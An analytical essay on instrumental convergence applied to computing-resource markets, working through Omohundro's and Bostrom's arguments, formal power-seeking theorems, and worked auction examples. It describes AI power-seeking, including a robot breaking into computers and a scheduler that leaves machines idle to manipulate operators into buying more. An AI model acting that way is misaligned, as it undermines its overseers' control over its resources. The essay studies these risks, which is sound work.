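# Whether agents in a market for computing resources come to accumulate resources as a means to their goals

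## The question and the terms it needs

Computers that serve many users must divide processor time, memory and storage among them, because users usually ask for more than the machines can supply. An agent here is a program that chooses its actions by how well their results serve some goal. A central controller is a program that decides how much each agent gets, so as to maximise one fixed objective. In a resource market, agents buy processor time, storage or other inputs with real money or internal credits. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have argued that agents with almost any goal have reason to gather resources. It is less clear whether that reasoning applies to many programs competing for the same machines, and whether it matters if a controller or a market divides the resources.

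An imaginary data centre has four processors and three programs. Each program gains less from each extra processor than from the one before, and the table gives these gains in points for an hour of use.

| Program | First processor | Second processor | Third processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Video encoder | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Backup job | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A controller whose score is the sum of these points gives each processor to the program that gains most from it. The four largest gains are 9, 8, 6 and 5, so the search index gets two processors, the other programs get one each, and the score is 28. A fifth processor would go to the video encoder and raise the score to 32. The shadow price of a resource is how much the best attainable value of an objective rises when the pool grows by one unit, so the shadow price of a processor here is 4.

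An auction could replace the controller. Suppose one credit is worth one point, and the auctioneer starts the price at 1 credit per processor and raises it by 1 at a time. A program asks for another processor only while its gain exceeds the price. The programs ask for seven processors at a price of 1, six at 2, five at 3 and four at 4, where the auction stops. The processors are split as before, and the final price equals the shadow price. This result depends on budgets, since a backup job with only three credits would drop out before the price reached 4. It also depends on honest bids, since the search index could make the auction stop at a price of 2 by asking for one processor when it has a use for two. The index is therefore not a price-taker, the economists' term for a buyer or seller too small to affect the price by its own actions.

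The controller has its own difficulty, since it needs to know the figures in the table and cannot get them reliably by asking users. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, a paper in favour of computing markets, observes that users who set their own priority weights have a strong incentive always to ask for the highest.

Google has tried something close to each arrangement. Its scheduler Borg, which assigns jobs to machines across the company's data centres, uses a single centralised algorithm for all jobs, according to *Workload Schedulers* (2025). Borg scores the available machines for each task and picks the most suitable, as *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) describes, though the current design runs several schedulers in parallel over a shared record of what is free. Borg fits the definition of a central controller only loosely, because the score ranks machines for a given task and does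 not determine which team's work deserves more of the pool. Users also give the scheduler inaccurate information, requesting more memory than their jobs need so that the system will not kill a job for exceeding its allocation. *Workload Schedulers* reports that users overestimate in more than 90% of cases, and that in some of these close to 98% of the requested resource is wasted.

The market version was an internal experiment at Google, described in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025). The work is much older than the paper's posting date, since the newest study it cites is from 2008. Google gave its engineering teams budget dollars and let them buy, sell and trade processor capacity, memory and disk space with one another and with the company. A rising-price auction like the one above set the prices, with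 around 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource, and starting prices were higher in crowded clusters. Over six auctions in several months, the price of oversubscribed resources rose and a number of teams moved to emptier clusters. Others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were, presumably because moving their software would have cost them more.

The discussion so far has covered only how to divide a given pool. The argument about goals and resources bears on whether the pool grows, whether anyone keeps part of it back, and who ends up with most of it.

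### Why different goals call for the same means

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal, not for its own sake. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that resources become such a goal for nearly every capable machine. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings the next year, gave the name "drives" to tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot that plays chess. Without special precautions, Omohundro (2008) warned, even this robot would try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. A later post, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, supplies the steps. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. More of either means more games won,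 so the robot adopts the subgoal of getting more of both, if need be by breaking into computers or robbing banks. (The same post has a rule for dividing resources among a system's own parts, which is a separate matter from getting more of them.)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such aims, including self-preservation and resource acquisition. The thesis describes a default and allows exceptions. According to the online reference entry *Instrumental convergence*, an agent might acquire only the minimum it needs if it incurs a penalty for its impact on the world and a bounded effort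 can satisfy its goals. Bostrom also allows that agents may find acquiring resources not worthwhile if they lack an easy way to do it, or if they compete with other agents of similar powers. Such competition is normal in a market. Some philosophers doubt the thesis more generally. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to analyze an agent whose desires are picked at random, and he denies that such an agent is more likely than not to acquire resources.

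### Three things called accumulation

"Accumulation" can mean several things, and an argument can establish one of them without establishing the others. Expansion is growth in the system's total resources, as when the data centre buys a fifth processor. Saving is keeping resources or credits unspent for later use, as when the search index receives ten credits, spends eight and carries two into next week. Saving becomes hoarding when it leaves others short, for instance when a team keeps a memory reservation it does not use while other jobs wait. Concentration is a rise in the share of resources held by a few agents, whether or not the total grows. If the search index takes over the backup job's processor, it goes from two processors to three, while the data centre's total stays at four.

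Expansion can happen without concentration, as it would if the data centre doubled to eight processors and every program's holding doubled too. The two credits that the search index saved do not change the number of processors or who is using them this week, though they may well change who uses them next week.

Using a fixed pool of resources more efficiently falls under none of these headings, although its effects can look like growth. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, one of its AI systems, found a scheduling rule for Borg that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google can therefore run more tasks on the same machines.

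A second distinction is between pursuing resources and merely ending up with them. An agent pursues resources when it chooses to accumulate them as a means to its goal. If the search index bids for a third processor so that its queries finish sooner, it pursues that processor. If the backup job crashes and the scheduler passes the idle processor to the search index, the index gains a processor it did not pursue. As a rough test, an agent that pursued extra processors as a means to faster queries would stop bidding for them if they no longer helped.

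An agent can pursue resources in this sense without a built-in desire for them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason, and remarked that we would not normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most have good instrumental reasons to do it. Some cases are hard to classify as either instrumental pursuit or built-in desire. *Instrumental convergence* describes a case where programmers give a system more computing power, the system achieves more, and training then reinforces the behaviour connected with the increase. Such a system could end up gathering processors much as a planner would, without ever having worked out that they help.

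Selection is a process in which some kinds of agent become more common or richer because they survive longer, grow faster or copy themselves faster. It can produce accumulation even if no agent pursues it. For example, if ten of a hundred trading programs with fixed habits happen to reinvest their earnings and the rest spend them, the ten may hold most of the credits after enough rounds, though no program has changed its behaviour or aimed at that outcome.

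A proposed mechanism can therefore be judged by which of the three results it produces (expansion, saving or concentration), whether any agent pursues that result, and which assumption would prevent the mechanism from working. The last is often the most informative. For example, if credits expire every Friday, agents cannot save them from one week to the next, however useful that would be, so a mechanism that depends on saving them across weeks cannot work.

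### The controller argument and two objections

Applied to a central controller, the reasoning of Omohundro and Bostrom can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The controller's objective is fixed.
2. More resources allow a higher score on that objective.
3. Some action available to the controller brings in more resources.
4. The controller picks the actions with the highest score.
5. Therefore the controller acquires resources.

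The argument concludes that the controller enlarges its pool because a larger pool serves its objective. The content of the objective hardly matters. A controller that scored programs by how many chess games they won or how many videos they encoded would also satisfy the second premise, provided that more processors meant more games or videos. This is the instrumental convergence thesis applied to a data centre, and it explains why the argument has seemed to cover so many cases.

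The third premise, that the agent can acquire more resources, is easy to overlook. A scheduler that can only choose among the machines already in the building cannot acquire more, even if more would raise its score. The premise becomes true once the scheduler can order machines from a supplier, rent capacity elsewhere or persuade its operators to buy more.

Costs matter too, because an action can be better than doing nothing and still not be the best one available. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a traveller who could reach San Francisco with a $20,000 ticket but could also buy one for $400. In the data centre, a fifth processor would add 4 points to the controller's score of 28. The controller buys it if that means giving up 3 points' worth of other things that count towards the score, since it ends up with 29, but not if it means giving up 5 points' worth, since it would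 end up with 27. The conclusion therefore follows only if at least one way of getting more resources is still better than the alternatives after its costs.

Two objections mainly dispute the importance of the controller in these steps. The first is that accumulation needs no controller or explicit designer, since it can arise from many separate agents investing, competing and surviving. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn of a related possibility, that groups of agents could develop goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual member. *Incentive Engineering*, an early proposal for computational markets, describes a simpler case, in which machine owners add processors whenever the price of processor time is high enough to make that profitable.

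The second objection is that whether accumulation occurs, and of which kind, depends on how the market works, specifically on who may add supply, whether credits keep their value, and whether a large bidder can move the price. In a small instance of this at Google, teams had more chances to profit from one auction to the next as price differences between resources widened. Stokely and colleagues report that this behaviour led the company to design a new budgeting process, partly to discourage hoarding.

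## Why a controller with a fixed objective would enlarge its pool

Omohundro's rule for finding the best division of a pool of resources among a system's own parts uses a calculation that also gives the value of a larger pool.

### From dividing a pool to enlarging it

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that systems able to redesign themselves will come to allocate their resources by a universal principle. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he derived the principle by minimizing the total running time of two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. A program with more memory usually runs faster because it can store answers instead of recomputing them, though each extra unit tends to save less time than the one before. If one program would speed up more from gaining a unit than the other would slow down from losing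 it, moving the unit shortens the total. At the best division no such move remains, so an extra unit would save the same amount of time in either program. Omohundro named this the resource balance principle and applied it to compilation time, learning time, the choice of processors for a machine, and the sizes of the heart and lungs.

The derivation works for any number of agents. Suppose agent i produces fᵢ(xᵢ) from xᵢ units, with each extra unit adding less than the last, and the pool holds R units. The controller maximises the sum of the outputs subject to the xᵢ adding up to R. The standard method attaches a multiplier λ to that constraint and maximises

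Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + λ(R − Σ xᵢ).

Setting the derivative for each xᵢ to zero gives fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every agent that receives anything, which is the resource balance principle. (An agent that receives nothing is one whose first unit would add no more than λ.)

The multiplier λ is also the shadow price, the amount by which the best attainable total rises for each unit added to the pool. This holds for a small increase however the controller divides it, because every agent turns its share into value at the same rate λ.

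In an invented example, two agents share a pool of 100 units. The weaker agent produces 3√x from x units and the stronger produces 4√x. One more unit adds 3/(2√x) to the weaker agent's output and 4/(2√x) to the stronger's. These gains are equal when the weaker agent has 36 units and the stronger has 64. Total output is then 18 + 32 = 50, and the shadow price is 3/12 = 4/16 = 0.25. An even split would give about 49.5.

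Suppose the controller can buy more units at 0.1 each, measured on the same scale as its score. The next unit is worth about 0.25 to it, so it buys. For a pool of size R, the best total score is 5√R and the shadow price is 2.5/√R. The controller therefore keeps buying until the pool reaches 625 units, where the shadow price falls to 0.1.

| Pool | Best split | Value | Shadow price | Cost of new units | Value less cost |
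|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 and 64 | 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 50 |
| 225 | 81 and 144 | 75 | 0.167 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 400 | 144 and 256 | 100 | 0.125 | 30 | 70 |
| 625 | 225 and 400 | 125 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 72.5 |
| 900 | 324 and 576 | 150 | 0.083 | 80 | 70 |

The controller stops enlarging the pool at 625 units. Buying 525 units costs 52.5 and adds 75 to the score, for a net gain of 22.5. The pool has grown more than sixfold, but the weaker agent's share is still 36%, so this is expansion without any concentration between the two agents. It is also pursuit, since the controller buys units only because they raise its score. The result does not depend on having a controller, since the two agents would rent 225 and 400 units if each could do so separately at 0.1 per unit.

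In his talk, Omohundro treated the drive to acquire resources separately from the balance principle and gave no equation for it. The shadow price connects the two. A controller buys another unit only if the shadow price exceeds the unit's cost, so two controllers that would both benefit from more resources can still acquire very different amounts. If the two agents produced only √x each, for example, the shadow price at 100 units would be about 0.07. Another unit would still help, but not enough to cover a cost of 0.1, so the controller would buy none.

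### What the theorems establish

The square-root example assumes that more units always raise the score. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled resources that have no value of their own and asked when an agent would gather them anyway.

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. It holds a set of resources and divides some or all of them among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources the agent does not allocate stay in its pool for the next step. The process halts after a finite number of steps. The agent's utility is the sum, over all regions, of a number that depends on the region's final state, and the agent picks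 the feasible plan with the highest utility.

A resource in this model can be energy, matter, or technology that makes new actions available. Resources left in the pool at the end add nothing to the agent's utility, so the agent can have only instrumental reasons to acquire them. To isolate those reasons, Benson-Tilsen and Soares look at a region whose state does not affect the agent's utility.

They then define two kinds of opportunity. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that may need some resources to run, returns at least what it used at every step, and produces something new at some step. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources. They give the example of making solar panels as a cheap lunch, since it uses energy at first and returns it later. But because the definition requires every step to return what it used, panels that take a year to return their energy qualify only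 if one step of the model lasts a year.

Lemma 1 concerns an agent with a workable plan that produces nothing new in some region to which the agent is indifferent. If a cheap lunch exists there that uses only resources the plan assigns to that region or leaves idle, the agent can add it to the plan and achieve exactly the same utility. The cheap lunch takes nothing that the rest of the plan needs and returns what it takes, so every other region ends up in the same state as before, and the change in this region does not affect the agent's utility. Theorem 1 applies the lemma to a plan that is already optimal. If a compatible cheap lunch exists, at least one optimal plan produces new resources in the region.

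The lemma shows only that acquiring resources does no harm. Suppose the data centre from the earlier example has an idle fifth processor in a storeroom, which the controller can switch on at no cost, and the controller's score counts only the work finished in the main hall. If the hall has no use for a fifth processor, the controller gets the same score whether or not it switches the processor on, so an optimal controller could leave it alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares go further than the lemma supports when they write, in their informal summary, that an agent will take an action that increases its resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

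Theorem 2 adds the condition under which the agent prefers to take resources from the region instead of being indifferent. Let u be the best result the agent can get outside the region without any resources from it. Suppose that some plan for the other regions would achieve more than u, and that a compatible cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources the plan needs when it needs them. Then every optimal plan produces new resources in the region, because a plan that takes nothing from it can achieve at most u elsewhere and so does worse than taking the cheap lunch and using its resources in the better plan. In the data centre, u is the 28 points available from four processors. A fifth processor raises the score to 32, so every optimal plan switches it on.

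Theorem 3 relaxes the assumption of indifference by letting the agent care about the region, as long as the most it could lose there is less than what it gains elsewhere. If running the storeroom processor could damage some stored tapes and lose the controller up to 3 points, the gain of 4 points still exceeds any possible loss, so the controller would still run it. If the damage could reach 5 points, the theorem no longer applies, and the controller has to compare the actual damage with the gain.

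Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as mathematically easy, and as trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are useful because they make the argument's conditions explicit. One condition, that a cheap lunch must return what it used, is hard for a controller that buys machines to meet. A controller that pays ten credits for a processor no longer has the ten credits, so an ordinary purchase is not a cheap lunch unless the processor earns the money back within the same step. The theorems therefore apply better to idle machines and unclaimed energy than to purchases. A purchase may still be part of the best plan, but showing this requires comparing the gain with the price, as in the square-root example.

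The theorems also give no result about quantity, since a single productive action in the region satisfies them. To get one, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or 1 cell, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It tries to maximise the final number of 1s, weighted by region.

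Suppose one region has weight zero and the others contain at least m cells set to 0. Every optimal plan then burns all the cells in the worthless region, or all but one, because any plan that left two unburned could be improved. If a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two cells and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned a valuable cell at some point. It could have burned one of the two worthless cells instead and used the energy from the other to set the valuable cell to 1. If the region has positive weight, the agent still disturbs it, leaving at most one 0 there, because it could burn one 0 and use the energy to change another into a 1.

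The result depends on the requirement that there be m zeros elsewhere. If the worthless region has 100 cells and only five zeros exist elsewhere, the agent can use only five units of energy. It burns five cells and would gain nothing from burning the other 95. In the published example, the agent strips the region because it can use at least as much energy as the region can supply.

Critics have asked how widely such results apply. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the theorems correct but unsurprising. He notes that someone has to choose the weights in the Bit Universe. If designers give the human region a high weight, the agent has reason to move resources into it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out how specific the model is, with its discrete regions and particular rules for how resources generate more resources, but still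 finds something importantly right in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. Both criticisms seem fair, but they weaken a claim about all intelligent agents more than a claim about a program built to maximise a score over a known set of machines.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that more resources may help achieve a goal, that agents may actually pursue those resources, and that they may pursue them to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The controller argument depends only on the first two claims, and it gets from the first to the second by assuming that the controller always picks the option with the highest score. A controller that also cares about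 other things, as Thorstad does, can fit the same mathematics if those things enter its score as costs, but not if they are rules that no gain can override.

### Where the argument fails or weakens

Suppose the controller in the square-root example gets no credit for value above 50. It reaches 50 with 100 units, so the shadow price of another unit is zero and it buys none at any positive price. Losing a unit would still reduce the value it produces by about 0.25, so it has as much reason as before to protect its pool. A controller that starts below the cap will also expand its pool until it reaches the cap. With 64 units it produces 40, and it would spend 3.6 on another 36 units to produce 50.

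A cap does less to limit accumulation when machines can fail. Suppose 100 units produce a value of 50, but there is an even chance that 36 of them will fail, leaving 64 units that produce only 40. The expected value is 45. By buying 36 spare units for 3.6, the controller can be sure of 50, or 46.4 after the cost. It then owns 136 units, though it needs only 100 when none fail. If the chance of failure were one in ten, the spare units would add only 1 to the expected value, which is less than the 3.6 they cost.

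Capping the score also differs from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any plan that is good enough. A satisficing controller that needs a value of 50 might pick either the plan that uses 100 units or the plan that buys 525 more, since both reach 50. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing would make a system safe, because the system could reach the threshold by building a powerful helper that pursues the goal without restraint.

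A system may also fail to follow the cap in its instructions. *BioBlue* (2025) reports that language models appear to balance several bounded objectives, but that over long interactions their behaviour drifts towards maximising a single measure without limit. The calculation still holds for a controller whose objective really is capped, but the finding is a reason to check whether a given system has such an objective, particularly if its designers only described the limit in words.

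The argument also needs a controller that can add to its pool, not merely one that would gain from a larger pool. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction precise with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A variable has value of control if the agent would do better by being able to set it. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over the variable only if its decision can affect the variable and, through it, the agent's utility. If a controller only ranks ways of dividing 100 units, the size of the pool affects its score and so has value of control. But no arrow runs from the ranking to the pool size, so the controller has no instrumental control incentive over it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that two concepts are needed because an incentive should help predict what an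 agent does, whereas an agent can value control over something it cannot influence.

In practice it can be hard to spot every arrow that leaves a decision. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to each person's interests. But posts also change opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the program could get more clicks by changing people's opinions, which its designers did not intend.

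A scheduler could also enlarge its pool by influencing the people who run the data centre. Suppose they buy 44 more units whenever jobs are left waiting at the end of a week. A scheduler that uses all 100 units in each of two weeks produces 50 + 50 = 100. If it leaves 19 units idle in the first week, so that jobs pile up, it produces 45 that week and 60 the next with 144 units, for a total of 105. It gains by causing a purchase, even though it can't buy units itself. To do this, it must plan over both weeks and represent how its operators respond, and a scheduler that scores machines for one task at a time does neither.

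An incentive to enlarge the pool does not show that the controller is pursuing a larger pool. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes between whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable and why an agent chose its policy. For example, engineers might give a scheduler a fixed rule to order more machines whenever 80% of the existing ones are busy. The rule might raise the score, but the scheduler did not choose it for that reason.

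Costs limit expansion more gradually. In the square-root example, the final pool is (2.5/c)² for a constant cost c per unit, so doubling the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the pool from 625 to about 156. A cost that rises as the controller buys also reduces the final pool. If the cost per unit climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.125 over the first 300 purchases, the controller stops after those purchases with a pool of 400.

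Only costs that enter the objective limit how much a controller acquires. A controller with no regard for others, like Omohundro's chess robot, might treat someone else's idle machine as costing nothing, and in the square-root example a controller facing zero cost always gains by adding more machines.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that acquisition costs are unlikely to protect the resources humans live on. A square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, they note, and the biomass on an average square metre holds about ten times that. They add that richer sources elsewhere would not be enough to make an agent leave Earth alone, since it could use both. (In their model an agent also trades only while trade brings in more than seizure would.)

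The claim about using both sources is right if the agent pays for energy with energy, because any net gain then adds to the pool, but it can fail if the agent pays with something else it values. For example, a controller that can buy unlimited units at 0.1 never buys from a supplier that charges 0.12. If the cheaper supplier has only 200 units to sell, the shadow price is still about 0.144 after the controller has bought them all. That is above 0.12, so the controller then buys from the more expensive supplier too.

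The controller also has more reason to buy when it has longer to use its purchases. Suppose the values in the example are produced every hour and a unit costs 1 to buy outright. With ten hours left, the controller again expands to 625 units, because each unit bought has ten hours to repay its cost. With four hours left, it buys nothing, because another unit would bring in just under 1. Slow delivery has the same effect. If the machines arrive six hours into a ten-hour run, only four hours of use remain, so the order is not worth placing.

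In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, too, a resource that arrives after the last useful action cannot improve the final state. Omohundro argued that systems will prefer to acquire resources quickly, both to use them for longer and to keep others from getting them first.

A short horizon only weakly limits the pool's growth if the controller can rent or resell machines. Suppose the controller has one hour left but can sell each unit afterwards for 0.8. Each unit then effectively costs 0.2, so the controller expands its pool from 100 units to about 156.

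### Why expansion does not imply saving

In every case so far where the controller buys units for reasons other than guarding against breakdowns, it uses them all. A high shadow price means that another unit would add a lot to the objective, which is a reason both to get more units and to keep them running. Processor time also cannot be stored, so leaving a processor idle for an hour today does not give the controller an extra hour tomorrow.

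Credits are different, because the controller can keep them. Suppose it receives 100 credits today and 100 tomorrow, and one credit rents one unit for a day. If it spends each day's credits as they arrive, its output is 50 each day, or 100 in all. If it saves 20 of today's credits for tomorrow, its output is about 44.7 today and 54.8 tomorrow, or 99.5 in all. Saving lowers total output even though the shadow price is positive on both days.

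Now suppose that tomorrow's work counts double. The best plan is to spend 40 credits today and 160 tomorrow, which raises the total from 150 to about 158. The controller saves 60 credits because, without saving, an extra credit would be worth 0.5 tomorrow and only 0.25 today. This is the resource balance principle applied to days instead of programs. The reason to save depends on the difference between the two shadow prices, but a controller can have good reason to expand its pool even when those prices are equal.

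Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems do not fill this gap. Their agent can always carry unallocated resources forward without penalty, but the theorems concern actions that produce new resources and don't cover how long the agent holds them. Resources left over at the end have no value, so saving them helps only if a later action makes better use of them.

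## How prices produce the same growth without a controller

The controller in the square-root example buys machines until another machine is worth no more than it costs. Separate owners and buyers can reach the same total even if none of them tries to maximise the combined output. A design from the 1980s shows how this could work inside a computer.

### An auction for processor time

In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs should pay for everything they use. *Markets and Computation* describes a scheme in which the owners of storage and processor time charge programs for using them. The programs pass these costs on to whoever they serve and may add a fee, so the human user ultimately pays. The companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, describes the auctions in detail.

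The owner of a machine auctions its time in short slices. The highest bidder gets the slice and pays the second-highest bid, so a program can bid what the slice is worth to it and has no reason to guess the other bids. But a program needs processor time to change its bid. If the price stays above the bid that a sleeping program left behind, the program never gets to run and raise its bid. Miller and Drexler solve this by letting bids rise automatically, at a rate the bidder picks from a list.

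These rates determine both the price and the shares. Suppose ten programs each raise their bids by 2 credits per slice and reset them to zero after running. Together the bids grow by 20 credits per slice, and the programs eventually spend everything they bid, so the price settles near 20 credits and each program gets about a tenth of the time. If another owner offers a second processor, the same 20 credits buy two slices, and the price falls to about 10. A third processor would bring it below 7. If providing a processor costs an owner 8 credits per slice, owners can cover their costs with two processors on the market but not with three.

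The ten programs follow fixed bidding rules and ignore the price, so the pool grows only because owners respond to the price. The pool can also shrink, since according to *Incentive Engineering*, owners would remove and sell processors if the price stayed well below the cost of adding more.

The round-robin scheduler, a common alternative, gives every running process an equal turn. A program can then take time from the others by splitting itself into more processes, which *Markets and Computation* compares to the overuse of a commons. When processor time has a price, a program that splits in two has to pay for the time both halves use.

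### Why the price equals the shadow price

Suppose the two agents in the square-root example rent units at a price p, and each values a point of output at one credit. Agent i chooses the xᵢ that maximises fᵢ(xᵢ) − p·xᵢ. The derivative of this is zero when

fᵢ′(xᵢ) = p.

This is the controller's condition with the price p in place of the shadow price λ. In both cases the agents' units must add up to the pool. Each extra unit adds less than the last, so the equations have only one solution, and the price that clears the market equals the shadow price.

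At a price p, the weaker agent asks for 9/(4p²) units and the stronger for 4/p², for a total of 6.25/p². They would ask for about 156 units at a price of 0.2 and about 69 at 0.3. At 0.25 they ask for exactly 100. The weaker agent then rents 36 units and the stronger 64, the same amounts the controller would have assigned.

The controller has to know both agents' output functions to find this division, while each agent in the market needs to know only its own function and the price. Some evidence suggests that traders with this little information can find the right price. *Markets and Computation* cites laboratory auctions in which people quickly reached the prices that are optimal according to economic theory, even though they did not know each other's preferences and could only submit bids and acceptances. Spencer Star obtained similar efficiency from programs with simple decision rules.

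The first welfare theorem is a standard result in economics that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other division of the resources would make one agent better off without making another worse off. It covers markets with many goods and does not require a common unit of value. It assumes that all agents are price-takers, that everything they care about has a price, and that they always have some use for more.

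To prove this, suppose another division made one agent better off and nobody worse off. At the going prices, the agent that gains could not have afforded its new bundle, or it would have bought it already. The other agents' new bundles must cost at least as much as their old ones, since otherwise they could have done better for the same money. The new division therefore costs more in total than the old one. But both contain the same resources at the same prices, so they must cost the same, which is a contradiction.

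### From a high price to a larger pool

Suppose anyone can supply more units at a cost of 0.1 each. At a price of 0.25, each new unit earns its supplier a profit of 0.15, so suppliers enter. Their entry lowers the price until it reaches 0.1, when no more suppliers enter. The pool then holds 625 units, as it did under the controller.

The outcome is different if one supplier owns all the units and can keep others out. Each unit it adds earns rent but lowers the price of all the rest. Its revenue from Q units is 2.5√Q, so another unit adds 1.25/√Q. That addition falls to 0.1 at 156.25 units, and the supplier stops there, with the price at 0.2.

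| Supply | Price | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Total | Output less cost of new units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | 0.25 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 50 |
| Single supplier | 0.20 | 56.25 | 100 | 156.25 | 56.9 |
| Open entry | 0.10 | 225 | 400 | 625 | 72.5 |

The price equals the shadow price in all three rows. With a single supplier, however, the price is higher than the cost of supplying another unit. The agents would gain 0.2 from a unit that costs 0.1 to provide, but the supplier does not provide it. Expanding from 100 units to 156.25 raises the supplier's revenue less costs only from 25 to 25.6, and expanding to 625 would cut it to 10.

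Entry also raises the two agents' combined gain, after rent, from 25 to 62.5, but it lowers the rent on the original 100 units from 25 to 10. Whoever owned those units therefore has a reason to keep newcomers out.

The market therefore produces the same expansion as the controller, even without a single program that has a fixed objective and picks the best action. Expansion still requires buyers who can pay for more resources and suppliers who can add them. As with the controller, the pool grows without resources becoming concentrated in one of the two agents.

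### What the result assumes

The calculation assumes that both agents are price-takers, which is doubtful when there are only two. If the stronger agent asked for 47 units of the fixed pool instead of 64, the price would fall to about 0.21 and its gain after rent would rise from 16 to about 17.7. Open entry removes this incentive, because when suppliers will provide units at 0.1, an agent that asks for less gets fewer units at the same price.

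Buyers also need money. *Incentive Engineering* calls a program "well-funded" if it has immediate access to ample funds, typically because it represents a human user. Under the paper's proposal, the program's work is guaranteed to run only while those funds last. Suppose the weaker agent has 4 credits. In the fixed pool, the price settles at about 0.22, and the weaker agent gets about 18 units instead of 36. Combined output falls from 50 to about 49. With open entry, the weaker agent can afford 40 units and the stronger still rents 400, so the pool grows to 440 instead of 625.

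This outcome is still Pareto efficient, because the weaker agent has nothing left to pay the stronger one for giving up units. The first welfare theorem holds even when budgets are very unequal. But the market's allocation then no longer matches that of a controller that maximizes total output, because units go to the agent that will pay most for them rather than the one that will produce most with them.

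The third assumption is that using a unit has no side effects on others. Suppose every unit does 0.05 of damage to people outside the market, through noise or a strained power supply. A controller that counted this damage would put the cost of each unit at 0.15 and stop at about 278 units. Suppliers who bear only the cost of 0.1 would still expand the pool to 625 units. *Markets and Computation* points out that activities within a computational system need not produce pollution or affect programs that have not consented. That is plausible for software, but much less so for the buildings and power lines that more processors require.

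Finally, a price that clears the market has to exist, and sometimes none does. Suppose there are two machines. A training job needs both and would pay 5 for the pair, while a web server needs only one and would pay 3. A controller would give both machines to the training job. For the web server to drop out, each machine must cost at least 3, but then the pair costs 6 and the training job drops out too. At lower prices, the web server wants one of the machines that the training job needs. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) states the usual condition for ruling out such cases, that the services are substitutes for one another. It adds that clearing prices also exist under many patterns of dependence between services.

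Even when the right price exists, it can be too hard to compute. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025) proposes a market where anyone from a data centre to the owner of a single device can sell computing time for jobs with deadlines. Finding the exact shadow price there is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The design therefore sets prices separately from matching jobs to machines, which it does with a quick rule that takes the best available option at each step. The equality of price and shadow price is best read as something a market approaches when it has simple goods and many traders.

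### Open and closed markets

In a closed market, agents pay with internal credits that nobody outside accepts. Suppose the weaker agent receives 9 credits a day and the stronger 16, and that credits expire at midnight and buy nothing except the 100 units. The agents spend all 25 credits, so the price is 0.25 and they get 36 and 64 units. If the operator doubles both grants, the price doubles to 0.5, but the agents still get 36 and 64 units. The higher price brings in no new machines, because hardware suppliers have no use for the credits. It also no longer equals the shadow price, which is still 0.25.

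*Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (2026) describes the market that Google uses to divide up its AI accelerators, which is an example of a closed market. Teams bid for a particular generation of chip, either in one location or anywhere, and the market clears every minute. A planning process outside the market decides how many credits each team gets. A high price in such a market moves chips between teams but does not buy any. Managers may treat the high price as a reason to order more, but the decision to expand is theirs.

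*Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a market in which groups of teams own some chips and buy others from a shared supply. A group's own chips are free to it, so its internal price is lower than the market's. For example, if a group owns 30 chips, buys 10 more at 0.2 each and spreads the cost over all 40, its teams pay 0.05 per chip. They will then use chips for work worth 0.06 per chip, while a team without chips of its own gives up work worth 0.19. Each group's price balances its own supply and demand, but the last chip is worth more in some groups than in others, whereas the controller's solution requires it to be worth the same in all of them.

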